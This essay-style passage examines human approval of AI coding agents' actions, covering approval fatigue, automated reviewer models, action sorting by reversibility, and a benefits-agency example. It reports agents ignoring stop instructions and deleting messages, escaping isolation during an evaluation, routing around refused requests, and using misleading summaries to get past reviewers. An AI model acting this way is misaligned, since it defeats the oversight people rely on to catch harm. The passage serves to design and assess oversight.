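Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Like a low override rate, these percentages don't show whether people are careless, since most requests are harmless.

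In an experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. The rate may also have fallen partly because the testers who clicked fastest got through the most requests, but even the early rate was very low.

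Surveys suggest that programmers check an agent's finished work more carefully than its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. In the survey, 63% checked code against the requirements and 56% inspected the changes, but only 20% logged or audited the agent's actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could be due to chance. Checking the code does not replace checking the actions, because an agent can read a password file or send data elsewhere without leaving a trace in the finished program.

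Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such problems. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of 107 software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so real habits may be worse. One practitioner interviewed for the study had stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a sign that the user wants the same answer in future.

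### Erosion or adaptation

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents weaken the oversight they depend on. Plans, commands and results arrive faster than a user can read them, so approval becomes a habit. The user also gradually loses the skill needed to judge the work. Developers may then count approvals as successes and use them to train the next model. That would favour agents whose plans are confident, simple and easy to skim, making careless approval even more likely.

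Mitchell and colleagues cite older research on automation and a study in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues predict the training loop but do not show that it has happened.

Six kinds of remedy have been proposed for people approving an agent's work with too little scrutiny. Designers can make people think at important moments, for example by asking them what assumption an approval rests on. They can also reserve approval for decisions that need judgement, and group related actions so that a person reviews them together. Employers can monitor whether people spend less time on reviews while approving just as much, although this is a form of workplace surveillance. They can also train people and have them practise without AI, limit how long anyone supervises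 an agent, and choose reviewers who don't benefit from approving its work.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets users' behaviour more favourably. New users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. It advises against laws that require a person to approve every action, because these would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer.

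The interruptions are weak evidence that users are guarding against harm. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or correct it, and next most often because it was slow or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Mitchell and colleagues also want to limit what agents can do and save people's attention for important decisions, so neither side defends having people approve every step. The two sides disagree about whether people can supervise well once they stop approving each step. The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose will work only if they keep people alert and skilled at a cost employers will accept. Most of the evidence for those remedies comes from older kinds of automation.

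Anthropic is right only if the limits hold and people notice harm while they can still reverse it. This is often realistic in programming, where people can run tests and restore an earlier version of a file. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the nearly one million actions it sampled from agents on its platform, or about 8,000, were irreversible. However, a model made this estimate from individual actions without seeing the rest of each task. Harm is harder to reverse in benefits work, where an officer who reviews outcomes at the end of the month may find a wrong deduction after the claimant has missed a rent payment.

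### Letting a second model approve

Some developers now use another AI model to approve most actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for its coding agent, Codex. The agent works in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and needs approval only for actions outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 would have interrupted the user. A second model reviewed these instead and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases, so three reached the user.

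In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers rejected only six of the 116 commands it let through, so adding their review would have raised the total blocked to just 943. Anthropic sells the product that includes this check, so it has an interest in the result. The experiment also provides little evidence of how well people would do with fewer requests and better information.

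Anthropic tested an earlier version of the automated check on 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what an employee wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to clean up a folder may want it to rename the files, not delete them. Users usually know what they meant, which suggests using the check to look for danger and asking users about actions that their instructions did not clearly cover.

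Someone still has to answer for using automated approval in place of a human approver. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their check does not guarantee security, and that an agent hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, where the check does not examine its actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Sorting actions before the agent starts

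An organisation can decide in advance how to treat each kind of action by asking whether anyone can undo it, how far its effects reach and who bears the loss if the action is wrong. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar approach, in which everyday low-risk actions go ahead and riskier ones stop for review. The table applies the three questions to an agent that helps the benefits officers.

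| Treatment | Can staff undo it? | How far does it reach? | Who bears the loss? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | There is nothing to undo | The claim the officer assigned | The officer, who loses a little time | Reading that claim's payslips, adding up earnings |
| Allow with a record | Yes, before another process uses it | The same claim | The agency | Drafting a letter, adding a note to the file |
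| Ask | No, or only after it has done harm | A claimant or another organisation | Usually the claimant | Sending a demand, changing a payment |
| Forbid | Often not | Many people, or the agent's own limits | People who had no say | Deleting original evidence, opening unrelated claims, changing its own permissions |

The answers depend on the circumstances as well as the type of action. Reading a file changes nothing, and 98.1% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues were more willing to allow it than other actions. But nobody can undo a leak of someone's medical records, so the agency should let the agent read only what the assigned claim requires. An officer can reverse a change to a claimant's bank details before the midnight payment run, but not after the run has sent the money to someone else.

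A programmer who carelessly approves a deletion often loses their own work, but when an officer carelessly approves a deduction, the claimant loses money and the officer loses nothing. The agency should therefore be stricter than a programmer would be about an action that is equally easy to reverse.

An experiment suggests that "ask" is not the cautious choice when a designer is unsure. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or rejected every action. Another group first wrote its own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private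 data.

The people who decided every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, while those who wrote rules blocked about 40%. The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions until they were asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, 133 did so because someone approved them when asked. Most people also chose "ask" for private data, although "never" would have blocked two of the unrequested actions without stopping anything the task needed.

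It isn't clear why the rule-writers approved more. Yan recruited some of them later than the other groups, and nobody risked real money or data. But even the group that saw all 18 approval requests allowed 40% of the actions nobody had asked for. A programmer might get far more requests than that in a day, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation, and asking less often may not by itself make people more careful. The agency should forbid anything the agent never needs and use "ask" only where an officer knows something that could change the answer.

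It should also sort actions using a fixed list wherever possible and require the agent to ask before taking any action not on the list. Yan tested a language model that sorted tools by their consequences. In a simulation of rules forbidding each type of action, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, but at that rate about one in seven irreversible actions would go ahead without approval.

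A limit also has to work when the agent does not follow instructions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. The agency should therefore enforce its limits in the payment and records systems, for example by giving the agent an account that can't delete evidence. It also has to test these limits, because they can fail. In July 2026, according to the evaluation group METR, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

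### Evidence the agent did not write

When an action needs approval, the officer needs a way to judge it without relying on the agent's account. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks using harmless-looking summaries to get past human reviewers. An agent can also mislead someone without being attacked, because it may have misunderstood the task.

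Anthropic's automated check receives the user's messages and the commands the agent proposes to run. The company leaves out the agent's explanations because they might lead the check to approve something dangerous. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the check did worse at catching agents that went too far.

An officer needs to see the details of an action as well as the command. For a change to a payment, the screen could show the old and new amounts, the payslip behind the change and the name on the bank account, all taken directly from the agency's records. For a letter, it could show the finished letter and the address on file. The screen should also show whether anyone can undo the action and until when, as Salerno and colleagues recommend. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less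 likely to allow several of the riskier types of action, such as destructive commands, but they may simply be more careful people.

An agent could also ask people to approve its plan. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have spotted a danger, and the agent may depart from a plan they approved. The agency could let officers approve a plan for a whole claim but require separate approval for the letter and the payment.

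One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped making requests and carried on in another way, and the person could not tell whether it was still complying with the refusals. An officer should be able to refuse either one action or every way of achieving the same result. "Don't send this letter" leaves the agent free to correct the letter and try again, while "don't contact this claimant" also rules out an email.

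Someone who did not give the agent its task should approve its most serious actions. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent submitted a harmful change to a real software project, and a human reviewer outside the system stopped it. The four benefits officers could approve each other's irreversible actions, provided they have enough time to review them properly.

### A day of requests at the benefits agency

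Suppose the agent would make 300 requests a day if it had to ask about everything. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take two and a half hours. A reviewer can barely open a payslip in 30 seconds, so most of that time would add very little protection.

After sorting the actions, the agency allows the 180 that only read or calculate, allows and records the 90 that staff can easily reverse, and blocks the ten that the agent should never take. Officers review only the 20 irreversible actions. At four minutes each, these reviews take 80 minutes. The officers spend 70 minutes less in total than before but have eight times as long for each irreversible action.

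They can use 40 of those minutes to check a random ten of the 90 recorded actions. If staff never look at the records, mistakes will build up even though each would have been easy to reverse. The head of the benefits service should also look at the blocked attempts, because a sudden increase could mean that the agent has misunderstood its task or that someone has changed its instructions.

The benefit depends on how well officers use the extra time. Suppose two of the 20 irreversible actions are wrong each day, or 40 in a month of 20 working days. If officers catch 10% of these errors when they rush through 300 requests, 36 wrong letters and payments go out each month. If they catch 65% when they have four minutes and the original records for each action, 14 go out. These rates are invented, and the agency would have to plant errors to measure its own. If officers still catch only 10%, the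 new arrangement saves time but protects claimants no better, and the agent should not be sending letters or changing payments at all.
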